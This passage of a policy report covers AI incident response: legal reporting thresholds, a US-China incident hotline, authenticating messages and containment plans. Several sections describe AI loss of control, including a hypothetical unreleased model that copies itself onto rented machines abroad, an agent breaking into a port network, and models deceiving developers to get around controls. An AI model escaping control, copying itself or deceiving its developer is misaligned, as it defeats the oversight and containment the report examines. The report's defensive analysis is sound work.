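According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. By the time a developer learns that a theft has led to such an injury, it will usually be too late to contain the copies. The EU's Code of Practice handles theft better because its five-day reporting deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches covers stolen weights.

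Gomez and colleagues illustrate the danger of waiting with an odd example, because their own procedure discards it. OpenAI closed the account of a user in Canada over violent activity but did not tell the police, since it saw no credible and imminent risk. The user later carried out a school shooting. This may have been a grave failure to warn, but AI did not cause the attack, and local police were the ones who needed the warning. The theft of a model is a much stronger argument for early international escalation.

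Judging incidents one at a time misses harm that is spread across many small incidents. In January 2026, thousands of unconnected Grok users created sexualised images of real people, including children, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. A rule that considers each image separately would never identify a major incident. EU banks already have to check every month whether smaller computer failures from the past six months share a root cause and together amount to a major incident.

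However, time limits can prevent related incidents from being grouped together. Analysts connected the incidents in the Russian influence campaign only months or years after they occurred, with help from intelligence services and journalists. By then, even the 90-day window had closed, and the procedure has no way to reopen it. A better rule would use the windows for automatic checks and let an official regroup older cases whenever new evidence connects them.

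### Legal thresholds that officials can and cannot measure

The EU AI Act counts an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights" as one kind of serious incident. Deciding whether an event fits this description can take a court months of argument, so an engineer on night duty cannot do it. Gomez and colleagues recommend agreeing on measurable substitutes beforehand. For hiring software, the rule might be that the company must report if the system rejects women twice as often as equally qualified men.

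Numerical thresholds are easier to apply, but the existing ones differ greatly. DORA, the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance, has the most detailed set, which is in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024).

| Law | What counts | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Harm from a catastrophic risk; death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Catastrophic risk: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident |
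| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of fundamental rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | None, though one death is enough |
| DORA | A failure that affects a critical financial service and crosses thresholds on several measures | Over 10 per cent of users or 100,000 clients; over 24 hours; two or more member states; over €100,000 in losses |

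SB 53's figures define a "catastrophic risk", and harm from such a risk is only one of the four kinds of critical safety incident, so the figures are not a general minimum for reporting. A theft of model weights or a loss of control counts if it injures even one person. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can count without any injury, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Gomez and colleagues' description of a single death as far below SB 53's minimums is therefore true only of the catastrophic-risk category. The wording leaves some doubt about whether that category requires more than 50 actual casualties, or whether fewer would suffice if the risk had been large enough.

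The definition of catastrophic risk in *California SB 53* (2025), as archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws, also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. It excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The California State Assembly's analysis adds that a fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage, so an AI-driven stock market crash could destroy far more than $1 billion in share value without meeting the definition.

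Suppose an AI fault locks 25,000 of a bank's 200,000 customers out of their accounts for 30 hours. The fault affects 12.5 per cent of customers and lasts more than a day, so it would be a major incident under DORA. It would probably not be a serious incident under the AI Act, because customers regain access, and SB 53 would not cover it because nobody is hurt.

DORA's thresholds are practical because the bank knows how many customers it has and how long the service was down. *Incident classification*, an unofficial guide to the rules, explains that the €100,000 threshold applies to the costs and losses the bank anticipates, so it can use an estimate instead of waiting for the final bill. An AI developer has no comparable list of the people its model has harmed.

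Copying the numbers themselves would be a mistake. Losses of €100,000 are common, and staff at an international office who received a report of each one would soon stop reading them. The combination of a percentage and a fixed number is more useful. A threshold of 10 per cent of a country's hospitals would catch a failure that hit every hospital patient in a small country, which a threshold of 100,000 people would miss.

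### Standing conditions and baselines

Better thresholds do not solve the problem of standing conditions, which are continuing harms that no single event starts or ends. The clearest example is the mental health risk that OpenAI found in about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users. The harm occurs in many countries and never stops, so the question about spread always has the same answer. Officials would either have to escalate every week, which would soon make escalation meaningless, or ignore the problem and fail to notice if it got worse.

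Gomez and colleagues propose watching for abnormal change instead. Banks already do this with fraud. They expect to lose some money to it every month, so they measure the usual amount, set a tolerance, and raise the alarm when losses exceed it. For chatbots, companies would have to agree on what to count and then measure it continuously before they could set tolerances.

Suppose a company checks the conversations of 100,000 randomly chosen users each week (an invented sample size) and normally finds signs of a mental health crisis in 0.07 per cent of them, or 70 people. For rare events like these, the number typically varies by chance by about the square root of the expected number, which here is a little over 8. If the company sets the tolerance at three times that, it raises the alarm at about 95 people. Chance alone would very rarely produce such a number, so something has probably changed,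 perhaps because of a new version of the model.

An increase from 70 cases to 95 is 36 per cent. If 500,000 people were already at risk, the same increase would add about 180,000. With a sample of only 10,000 users, the company would expect 7 cases and raise the alarm at 15, so it would notice only after the rate had roughly doubled. Detecting rare harms therefore takes large samples, which only the developers can collect.

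If a company compares each month only with the one before, a steady increase of 3 per cent a month will never set off the alarm, though it adds up to 43 per cent in a year. Regulators should therefore keep comparing against the original baseline. They also need an absolute limit, because otherwise a company whose product was harmful from the start could treat that level of harm as normal.

The data for this do not exist yet. OpenAI has estimated how many weekly users show certain risk factors. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the chatbot could distort people's beliefs, values or actions. It found severe forms in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations and mild forms in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. The two companies measure different things in different units, so nobody can tell which product is safer. Both published one-off studies rather than continuous figures,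 and OpenAI did not break its estimate down by country.

Public databases cannot provide the missing baseline, because one built on news reports would mostly track journalists' interests. Reports of discrimination by AI fell in 2025, for example, but there is no evidence that discrimination itself fell. More than a third of recent incidents also have no known developer, so officials cannot check whether those incidents share a cause.

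Full agreement on definitions could take years. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, suggest starting with working definitions, even imperfect ones, and combining aggregated data from several companies. This is a reasonable start because a company that counts the same thing the same way every week can detect a sudden change in its own product, even if its figures cannot be compared with other companies' figures.

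### How far to trust the test

The test was good at finding faults in the procedure, but ten cases are too few to show how often the procedure would be right. Even if ten randomly chosen incidents had all been sorted correctly, the true error rate could be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. These cases were not random, and two of them overlap, since the planting of propaganda in training data was part of the Russian influence campaign. Most also have no agreed correct answer to compare the result with.

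Gomez and colleagues also tested their own framework, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have judged the cases differently. Their own ratings are not always consistent. In their summary of results, they rate the combined harm from the Grok images at level 3, so the case escalates only because the harm crossed borders. Elsewhere they rate it at level 4 or 5 and attribute the escalation to the severity question. This is partly because the scale suits deaths and financial losses better than humiliation or distress. The scale also doesn't account for who the victims are, so it rates sexualised images of children no higher than those of adults.

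A more convincing test would be to give the same case files to several teams that had no part in writing the criteria. The files should contain only what officials knew on the first day. If the teams reached different conclusions, the criteria would need rewording before any government relied on them.

The procedure's treatment of military AI is contradictory. The written criteria exempt no field, yet the assessors discarded the Israeli case because it was military. According to press reports, AI systems helped Israel's military select 37,000 targets in Gaza, with about 20 seconds of human review for each. The military disputes this account. The assessors estimated the harm at level 5, the highest in the test. They suggest that officials at least record such incidents and refer them to another body.

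In practice, which incidents are considered for an international response will probably depend on national exemptions. The AI Act does not apply to purely military systems, and few governments would let a civilian office examine their weapons. Some of the most dangerous incidents, such as two navies' surveillance systems setting off each other's alarms, would therefore fall outside the procedure. Defence ministries would need their own way to sort these incidents within minutes.

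## Communication channels between governments during an AI incident

Once officials decide that an incident concerns another country, they have to tell its government, sometimes within minutes. A public inbox like the one OpenAI used after the Medicare breach is too slow. An incident line needs someone on duty at both ends at all times, and a way for each side to check that a message comes from the other.

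### The first hours

Suppose an American AI developer discovers that one of its agents has broken into the network of a Chinese port, and the port's cranes have stopped. The US government has to tell Beijing what happened, so that the port's engineers know where to look, and say that it did not order the intrusion. It also needs to ask for something specific, such as time to investigate before China retaliates. Finally, it has to prove that the message is genuine, because a hacker could send a false one to provoke a conflict.

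A denial alone will do little to convince Beijing that nobody intended the intrusion. Suppose Chinese analysts think at first that an attack and an accident are equally likely. If an innocent government always denies an attack and a guilty one denies it nine times out of ten, a denial should lower their estimate of the probability of an attack only from 50 to 47 per cent.

Suppose the message also lists the internet addresses the agent is using and the accounts it has taken over, so that the port can shut it out. An attacker would lose its access by sending this list. If innocent governments would send such a list 80 per cent of the time and guilty ones 5 per cent, the probability of an attack falls to about 6 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why a government should include facts that a real attacker would want to hide. A warning is also more convincing if it arrives before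 the other side has noticed anything.

### A draft of the first message

The OECD's reporting form is much too long for this purpose. A first message about the port could fit on one page:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Number, time and urgency | Message 14, 06:50 UTC. Emergency, not a drill. |
| What happened | An AI agent entered the port operator's network at about 04:00 UTC. Confirmed. |
| Is it still going on? | The developer has stopped the agent. Other copies may be running. Unconfirmed. |
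| Source | Name of the developer and version of the model |
| Intention | We have no indication that any US government body ordered this. A senior official will confirm. |
| How to contain it | Block the 12 addresses and reset the 3 accounts listed below. |
| Our own measures | US forces have not changed their alert level. |
| Request | Please keep the port's records, and do not retaliate while we investigate. |
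| What we do not know | Whether the agent reached other ports |
| Next message | By 07:50 UTC, even if there is no news. Name and direct number of the duty officer. |

The wording about intention is cautious because a duty officer may not have clearance to know about her own country's secret operations. If she issued a false denial, even in good faith, other governments would have no reason to trust the next one.

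The safest facts to share are those the other side could find in its own records, such as times, addresses and affected accounts. Naming the developer and explaining how to stop the agent would reveal little more. The sender should leave out the model's weights, the intelligence sources that helped find the agent, and the gaps in its own defences. Whether to share the software flaw the agent used is harder to decide, because the port needs to repair it but American ports may run the same software. The sender can first name the service the port should disconnect, then explain the flaw once a repair is available.

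Both governments should agree on the form and translate its fixed parts in advance. They should also let the duty officer send the first message without a minister's permission, because getting permission could easily take longer than writing the message.

### The US-China incident line

In September 2026, a few days after a near miss came to light, the United States and China agreed to set up an incident line. According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary that cites CNN, an American military analyst used a chatbot that spring to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and neither government has publicly connected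 the episode with the line.

A hotline to Beijing probably would not have prevented a boarding. The commanders had a reason not to call, because if the report had been true, the call would have warned the ship. The hotline would have been more useful an hour later, if American troops had boarded the ship and found nothing.

The agreement took shape over about a week, and the two governments have added little to it since:

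- **20 September:** US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposes to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng that the countries notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. They leave export controls on chips out of the talks, and Beijing does not immediately say whether it accepts, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.
- **25 September:** Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping end their Washington summit without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*.
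- **26 September:** Both governments have now published statements that they will establish "a bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. They also agree to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).
- **10 November:** Bessent says that a new dialogue on AI should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", as ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.
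- **19 November:** Trump and Xi meet again in Shenzhen. According to Bessent, they agree that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

The statements of 26 September are promises to set up a line, not a signed text on how it will work, so they are compatible with reports that the summit produced no AI agreement. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, treats the line as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals less likely to misread each other. It has no enforcement or verification and does not limit what either country builds.

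EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that two days before the Shenzhen meeting, the public still did not know who would staff the line, which incidents were reportable or what should happen after an alert. It cites the writer Christopher LaRoche's warning that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical fault for an attack. Huxiu describes a related dispute over who decides whether a threat to national security is serious, a threshold China does not want the United States to set alone. The simplest solution is to let the sender decide, because an unnecessary message takes up a few minutes of the other side's time, while a negotiated definition might not cover the first incident that occurs.

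Economic officials are in charge, which is also unusual. Bessent leads for the United States, and China's commerce ministry said that the first AI dialogue took place under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). This probably helped them reach an agreement, because the trade negotiators were already meeting regularly. But a tariff dispute could now interrupt work on the line, and a finance ministry is unlikely to have someone available at night who can read an AI agent's records. Trump and Xi could settle some of this in mid-December, when they are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

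### Proposals by Cantwell and the head of MI6

On 7 October 2026 Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the US Senate's commerce committee, proposed a secure channel with China modelled on the Cold War hotline. IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026) reports that the channel would cover a major malfunction, loss of control over an autonomous system, or another serious incident that threatened either country's security. Cantwell also wants the United States to share information about serious incidents with its allies. Her plan is more specific about the channel's purpose than the September statements, but it is not law.

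In a speech in Doha on 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, called for "crisis hotlines and incident reporting" with China. *UK spy chief seeks AI crisis hotlines with China* (Lin, 2026) reports that she acknowledged the security challenge China poses to Britain but argued that the two countries still had reason to cooperate. Chinese companies are among the leading makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Metreweli pointed out that developers cannot recall these models after release. If a Chinese developer found a dangerous flaw in one, British users would need to hear about it quickly, and a hotline between Washington and Beijing would not guarantee that.

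### Why some hotlines worked

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between the American and Soviet leaders took hours to arrive, so Moscow broadcast its acceptance of the final terms on the radio. The two governments opened a direct link the next year. It used teleprinters, machines that print typed messages, rather than telephones. Each side wrote in its own language, so the recipient's experts did the translating and leaders had time to think. Operators sent test messages every hour.

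The link helped during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and the US Navy sent aircraft towards the ship. Soviet commanders could have taken this as the start of an American intervention, so President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow what the aircraft were for. The message was short and arrived in time, and Soviet forces could check it against what they saw.

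The nuclear risk reduction centres, which opened in Washington and Moscow in 1988, handle more routine messages, such as notices of missile launches and other matters that arms treaties require the two countries to report. Under the New START treaty alone, they exchanged more than 25,000 notifications. When Russia suspended that treaty in 2023, it said it would still announce launches of long-range missiles. In 2013 the two countries also agreed to use the centres for serious cyber incidents, which sets a precedent for using an existing channel to deal with a new kind of danger.

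Communication between the American and Chinese militaries has been much less reliable. For hours after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, Chinese leaders did not take US officials' calls. The two defence ministries set up a telephone link in 2008, but China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. China had already suspended several military contacts in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The two countries did not agree to restore those contacts until November 2023.

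The Chinese telephones worked, so equipment does not explain the difference. A call between ministers is a political event, and a government can show its anger by refusing one, but a written notice to a duty office arrives whether or not anyone wants to talk. The Moscow centres also handled routine work every week, while the Chinese link was used mostly for special occasions.

The two governments also disagreed about the purpose of a hotline. Many Chinese strategists argue that reliable crisis communication would encourage more American patrols near China's coast by making them safer. This objection is weaker for AI, because a Chinese model could just as easily cause damage in the United States, and China would then need the American government to answer its call.

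### Who should be at each end?

Leaders can order restraint, but they need advisers to tell them what an AI agent has done. Military officers are on duty all night and can stop alert levels from rising, though a message from a rival's armed forces may itself look threatening. Technical experts can understand the evidence fastest but cannot make promises for their government. Chatham House, a British think tank, credits direct links between experts with helping the response to WannaCry, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017.

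Governments can use more than one of these channels. The American-Russian cyber arrangement of 2013 included a link between technical teams, the risk reduction centres for formal notices, and a telephone line between senior officials. An AI line could do the same through a permanent duty office that receives every message and calls the experts, the military or the leader's staff as needed. The duty office would be too slow for two navies whose surveillance systems are setting off each other's alarms, so their headquarters need their own direct line.

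**Bilateral and shared channels.** Connecting every pair of 20 countries would require 190 links, whereas a shared centre would need only 20. A shared centre is also the better way to warn everyone about a flaw in a widely used model. But a government that may have caused an incident will speak more openly to the victim alone than to all 19 other governments. Chatham House also expects multilateral forums to be too slow for an emergency, though they can agree on common terms beforehand. The best solution is to have both private lines between rivals and a shared alert for dangers that affect everyone.

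A single office should receive messages about both AI and cyber incidents. In the first hour, the victim often cannot tell whether an intruder is a person or an AI agent, and officials with two lines may lose time deciding which to use. Experts cited in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) also see cybersecurity as a promising area for cooperation. One disadvantage of a combined channel is that governments spy on each other's networks all the time and are used to denying it, so officials might treat a message about AI as another routine accusation. AI messages therefore need their own label and form.

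Chatham House recommends that companies expand their emergency channels to their own governments, because companies hold most of the evidence. This is safer than connecting companies directly to a rival state. An American company that called Beijing by itself might reveal secrets, break the law or contradict Washington. But its engineers should be on call to answer questions, since they will know better than any official whether the AI agent has stopped. The company also has to call its own government immediately, or officials will have nothing to tell the other government.

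### The case against hotlines

Sceptics doubt that a hotline would work when it mattered most. The 2023 balloon incident supports them, because China refused the call during the kind of dispute the two countries had installed the hotline to handle.

The other side may also lie. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter protested over the hotline. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev replied that the Afghan government had invited the troops, although they had just killed the Afghan president. In an AI incident, an attacker could call a deliberate intrusion an accident and ask the other government to wait an hour while the intrusion continued. The lie would gain the attacker little if that government blocked the intrusion at once and delayed only its retaliation.

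Finally, a truthful warning can help a rival by revealing which software a developer's agents can break into, or that the developer cannot control them. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that does not reveal sensitive details, though he warns that distrust could hinder even this. Some leakage is unavoidable, and it is worth accepting when the recipient would otherwise see an unexplained attack on its power stations, but probably not for a minor intrusion that is already over.

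The usual reply to the sceptics is that regular contact matters more than equipment. Kelly and colleagues call for "a habit of talking" in the title of their paper. Frequent tests find faults sooner. If a line breaks at a random time, the fault will go unnoticed for an average of six months with yearly tests, compared with half an hour with hourly tests. Drills also show whether the person on duty knows what to do with a message. Officials who have worked together are better at judging whether an odd phrase is a threat or a clumsy translation.

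Regular contact also makes silence easier to interpret. If the Chinese office has answered every test for a year and then ignores an emergency message, the Americans can infer that the silence is probably deliberate. On a line that nobody uses, it could mean a broken machine. But a government that answers tests can still refuse to answer in a crisis, and in 2022 China broke off military contacts it had kept up for years. The two governments should at least agree that neither will suspend the incident line as a protest. They may break that promise, but doing so would be a more serious step than declining a telephone call.

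### Forged voices and false messages

In November 2008, during the terrorist attacks on Mumbai, a caller pretending to be India's foreign minister threatened Pakistan's president with war, and Pakistan put its air force on alert. The caller only had to get past the president's staff and sound convincing. AI has since made it easy to forge a particular person's voice. In 2025, an impostor used AI-generated voice and text messages to pose as US Secretary of State Marco Rubio and contacted at least three foreign ministers.

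AI can also distort a genuine message. If a translation program translates "agent" as "spy" when the sender meant an AI agent, the sentence "our agent has entered your network" becomes a confession of espionage. An AI summary might leave out the word "unconfirmed". Governments should agree on a glossary, and a human translator should read the original before anyone acts on it. A flood of false alerts could bury a real one, so the line should accept messages only from known senders.

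The best protection against forged text is a digital signature. The sender's machine uses a secret key to calculate a code from the message, and the recipient checks the code with a matching public key that diplomats have handed over in person. If anyone changes a single character in transit, the check fails. Each message also needs a number and a time, or an intruder could record a real alert and send it again a month later. Signatures also make it harder for a government that receives a message to claim later that it thought the message was fake.

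A signature proves only that someone used the right key. Someone may have stolen the key, or a forged call from a minister may have tricked the duty officer into sending the message. For the most serious messages, the two offices therefore also need a code procedure. The recipient could ask for the word on a certain line of a paper list that they exchanged at their last meeting, and cross it out after use. Someone with a perfect copy of the minister's voice would still not know the word. The recipient can also hang up and call back on a number it already has. Two officers should approve any message that asks for a change in military readiness. These checks should take two or three minutes at most, or people will skip them in an emergency.

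A channel between governments is no help if the incident has disabled the network it runs on. The original Moscow link had a radio circuit as a backup for its cable. An AI line also needs a second route, one that does not share cables, software or a supplier with the first. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, is developing CATALINK, a system meant to let the leaders of several countries, especially those with nuclear weapons, exchange messages when ordinary communications have failed or can no longer be trusted. The design favours simple devices and open technology so that each government can inspect the equipment itself instead of trusting a rival's engineers.

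CATALINK would be more useful for AI incidents if duty offices also had terminals, because leaders will seldom be the first to know. Governments would have to install and test it together before a crisis, which requires some of the cooperation that the United States and China have lacked. Until then, each embassy can keep a satellite telephone, a sealed set of codes and a paper list of the other side's duty officers.

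## What a response plan must contain

An official who receives an alert over an incident line needs a plan for what to do next. The plan has seven parts, listed roughly in the order officials will need them. The last column shows how a government might fill them in for the grid example, where an AI agent that balances electricity supply obeys hidden commands.

| Part | What the plan has to settle | Grid example |
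|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Who is in charge, and who takes over if the incident grows | The grid operator leads until a second region loses power, then the energy minister |
| Activation | Which events start the plan, and who can start it if none of them fits | The same fault at two utilities within a day |
| Legal powers | What the leader may order, and under which law | The operator may order utilities to disconnect the agent |
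| Containment | Which measures are ready, from the mildest to the most drastic | Limit what the agent controls, then disconnect it |
| Public information | Who speaks, and how often | A minister and an engineer brief the press together every three hours |
| Restoration | Which services return first, and what has to happen before anyone uses the system again | Hospitals come first, and the agent stays off until outside testers have checked the repair |
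| Ending | Who ends the emergency, on what evidence, and what happens to the special powers | The minister ends it after 72 hours of stable supply, and all orders lapse |

Deciding who leads the response is likely to cause the most trouble, because the nature of an AI incident can change within hours. The company would handle a software fault, the energy ministry a blackout, and the security services a suspected foreign attack. Wasil and colleagues therefore wanted the US government to settle each agency's responsibilities beforehand. The plan should also specify which event transfers the lead from one office to the next, or each may assume the other is in charge.

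No list of triggers will cover every event, so a duty officer should be able to start the lowest stage of the plan on her own judgement. That stage should take very little money or effort. She might call the experts together and tell everyone involved to keep their records.

### RAND's findings on loss of control

Loss of control is probably the hardest kind of incident to plan for. In a July 2025 RAND study, Somani and colleagues found no agreed definition of it and no consensus on which AI abilities could lead to it or what the best warning signs were. Detection depended mostly on developers' own tests, with few outside checks. Companies' safety frameworks handled escalation differently, and there was no clear threshold for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

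They also doubted that containment would be reliable. Firewalls, malware detection and other ordinary security tools are essential but may not be enough, and containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. A plan therefore needs to cover what to do if the system keeps running, such as protecting the services it could damage.

RAND's researchers recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition and detection criteria, and that governments track computing resources. Developers should specify when to escalate an incident, rehearse the procedure, and prepare quick, flexible containment measures. Governments should protect whistleblowers and consider compulsory reporting. The researchers also want more work on containment methods, better security for model weights, and safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments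 that a system is safe enough to use.

Fifteen months later, there was still no threshold. In October 2026, three US agencies (NIST, NSA and CISA) published voluntary guidance for developers, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It uses "super intelligence" to mean advanced AI. The agencies advise each developer to set its own criteria and severity scores, and list severity scores among the areas for future work. Two companies could therefore rate the same event differently, and only one of them might call the government.

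The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that get past the operator's limits. An agent that obeys an attacker's hidden commands does not qualify, because the attacker instructed it. The flaw in the grid agent would thus fall outside the definition. This distinction makes sense for researchers studying the causes of incidents, but responders will rarely know the cause in the first hour, so their plan should apply whether or not an attacker instructed the agent.

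### An unreleased model on rented computers

Suppose a copy of an American developer's powerful, unreleased model turns up on machines rented from a hosting company in Australia. At first, nobody knows whether a thief, an employee or the model itself is responsible.

| Time and event | Who leads | Whom they must call | Power they need | What could stall them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 0: a technician at the hosting company finds an unfamiliar AI model on a customer's machines | The hosting company's night manager | The developer named in the files, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre | A contract that lets the company suspend the account | The developer has no emergency number, and the manager is afraid of cutting off an honest customer |
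| Hour 2: the developer's security team confirms that the model is its own | The developer's head of security, but only for its own systems | CISA, the US cyber agency, and the hosting company | Authority to stop the model in-house without waiting for the chief executive | Lawyers want certainty before the company admits anything |
| Hour 3: the duty officer at the Cyber Security Centre activates Australia's plan | The National Cyber Security Coordinator | The AI Safety Institute, ministers and the US government | An order to isolate the machines and keep the evidence | Officials argue about whether this is a cyber incident |
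| Hour 5: a hospital reports that its appointment system has failed, because it ran in the part of the data centre that is now isolated | The coordinator, with the health department | The hospital, and everyone else who rents machines there | Authority to decide whose service returns first | Nobody has a list of the customers who depend on the data centre |
| Hour 8: investigators learn that the same customer has rented machines in a third country | The third country's government | Its own hosting companies | An order to search customer records and isolate machines | The government suspects a spying operation, or has no duty office |
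| Hour 12: journalists hear about the search | An Australian minister | The other two governments, before she speaks | Permission to publish facts that the developer regards as secret | Each government wants different wording |
| Day 7: search teams have found no more copies | The minister who approved the emergency orders | Parliament and the other governments | Authority to end the orders | Nobody wants to sign a statement that it is over |

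A night manager at a private hosting company has to make the first and most useful decision, which is whether to suspend the account. He can do that in minutes, whereas a government might need hours to order it. He should isolate the machines rather than wipe them, because investigators need to find out how the model got there. The government should have told hosting companies this long before the incident.

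American officials might hear about the model from the Australian government before they hear from the developer. Under California's SB 53, a theft or loss of control counts as an incident only once it has injured someone, so the developer may have no duty to report on the first day. In CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026), Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan point out that no part of the US government oversees the capabilities of models that companies use only internally.

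The action in the third hour could easily be delayed until the third day. Australian ministers can direct the owners of critical infrastructure to act in a serious incident, but the law does not treat advanced AI computing as a distinct source of risk, so lawyers would first have to establish whether it covers this hosting company. The action in the eighth hour could be delayed even longer, because a formal request for legal help from another country can take months. The two governments would have to rely on the third government acting under its own law, which it will do only if it believes them.

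The timetable is also optimistic about how soon the developer would come forward. The Hugging Face breach also involved an unreleased model, and OpenAI did not reveal that its models were responsible until days after Hugging Face had announced the attack, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #78*. If the developer in the example took as long, Australia would have to act without knowing whose model it was. Its plan should therefore let officials isolate a suspicious model before anyone knows who owns it.

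### Containment and what it costs

**Withdrawing a model.** A company that runs a model on its own machines and offers it over the internet can switch it off for everyone within minutes. Withdrawal is least disruptive before release, when nobody depends on the model yet. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model in August 2026 because internal tests had revealed "critical" hacking abilities. After release, withdrawing a model also stops every service built on it. Going back to an earlier version can keep those services running, but this only works if that version doesn't have the same flaw.

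Defenders may also need the model. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) says Hugging Face could not use OpenAI's or Anthropic's most advanced models to analyse the attack on it, because American companies restrict access to them. A plan should list the organisations that keep access when a model is withdrawn, such as cyber agencies and the victims' security teams.

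A government can cut off computing power by ordering a hosting company to stop the machines, even if the person who rented them refuses to cooperate or cannot be found. This is the only way to stop the copy in the Australian example. It works only where officials know which machines to stop and have authority over their owner. A shutdown can also cut off other customers who share the equipment, as the hospital did, and an abrupt one can destroy evidence.

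**Isolating networks.** Responders who do not know which system is causing the harm can disconnect the whole network it is on. The machines keep running, so investigators can examine them, and the damage cannot spread through that connection. But a hospital that disconnects its network also loses contact with laboratories, pharmacies and ambulances. Officials should use this measure early and on a small area, because the disruption grows quickly with the size of the network.

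All three can harm people who had nothing to do with the incident. Suppose 1,000 organisations use a model with a dangerous flaw, and 50 of them are hospitals and utilities without a working fallback. If the provider cuts everyone off at once, patients may die. It could instead cut off the other 950 immediately and give the 50 four hours to switch to manual work, with their staff approving each of the model's actions until then. The 50 are also the most attractive targets, so they would have to keep outside data away from the model during those hours.

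The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, would have the Department of Homeland Security write rules on how companies must be able to shut down their models. The department would have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities or moving customers to a backup, as well as the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that businesses still worry about losing services they rely on.

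Customers can reduce the cost of a shutdown themselves, for example by keeping a manual fallback. In May 2026 the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes countries advised organisations to assume that AI agents may behave unexpectedly and, according to the AI company TinyFish, to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". A fallback costs money every year, though, and looks wasteful until a shutdown happens.

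### Models that nobody can recall

None of this works on a model that people have already downloaded. Websites can remove the file and large hosting companies can refuse to run it, but existing copies keep working. Schneier on Security concludes that kill switches, export controls and pauses are "all futile", because most apply in only one country, do not affect models on users' own machines, and do not account for how fast AI is developing elsewhere.

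Repairing an open model after its release will do little to stop criminals, who will keep any copy that is useful to them, but it can limit accidents. If a model has a flaw that makes it delete patients' records, the hospitals that use it will want to know and will install a repair the same day. The main difficulty is finding those hospitals, because nobody keeps a list of who has downloaded a model. Governments could ask essential services to register the open models they use, and use the register to send warnings within the hour.

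With misuse, responders must protect the targets instead. If people are using an open model to attack a certain brand of water pump controller, the government cannot take the model away, but it can get the controllers repaired or disconnected. To guard against biological weapons, it can ask companies that sell synthetic DNA to check orders more strictly. These measures take longer than a shutdown, so officials should prepare them before a dangerous model becomes public.

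### Restoring services and ending the emergency

The plan needs a list that puts hospitals, water and power first, so that services don't return in whatever order engineers happen to repair them. Someone has to update the list as companies change suppliers. The AI system itself should come back last. NIST, NSA and CISA advise developers to check and strengthen containment before they let an agent resume work, because the weakness that allowed the first incident may still be there.

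It is harder to decide when a loss of control is over, because search teams cannot prove that no copies remain. In the Australian example, suppose that after the first week officials put the chance of another copy at 40 per cent. If a copy exists, each day's search has a 50 per cent chance of finding it. After one day without a find, the probability that a copy remains falls to 25 per cent, and after five such days to about 2 per cent. These figures assume that each search is independent. If the copy is in a country whose hosting companies refuse to look, more searching elsewhere will not find it.

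Officials should therefore end the emergency in stages. They can give up their special powers once the remaining risk is small enough for ordinary services to handle, but keep a small team searching for some months. CNAS's *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025) also recommends a standing procedure for reviewing incidents. The people who led the response should give evidence to that review but not run it.

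### What to tell the public before the cause is known

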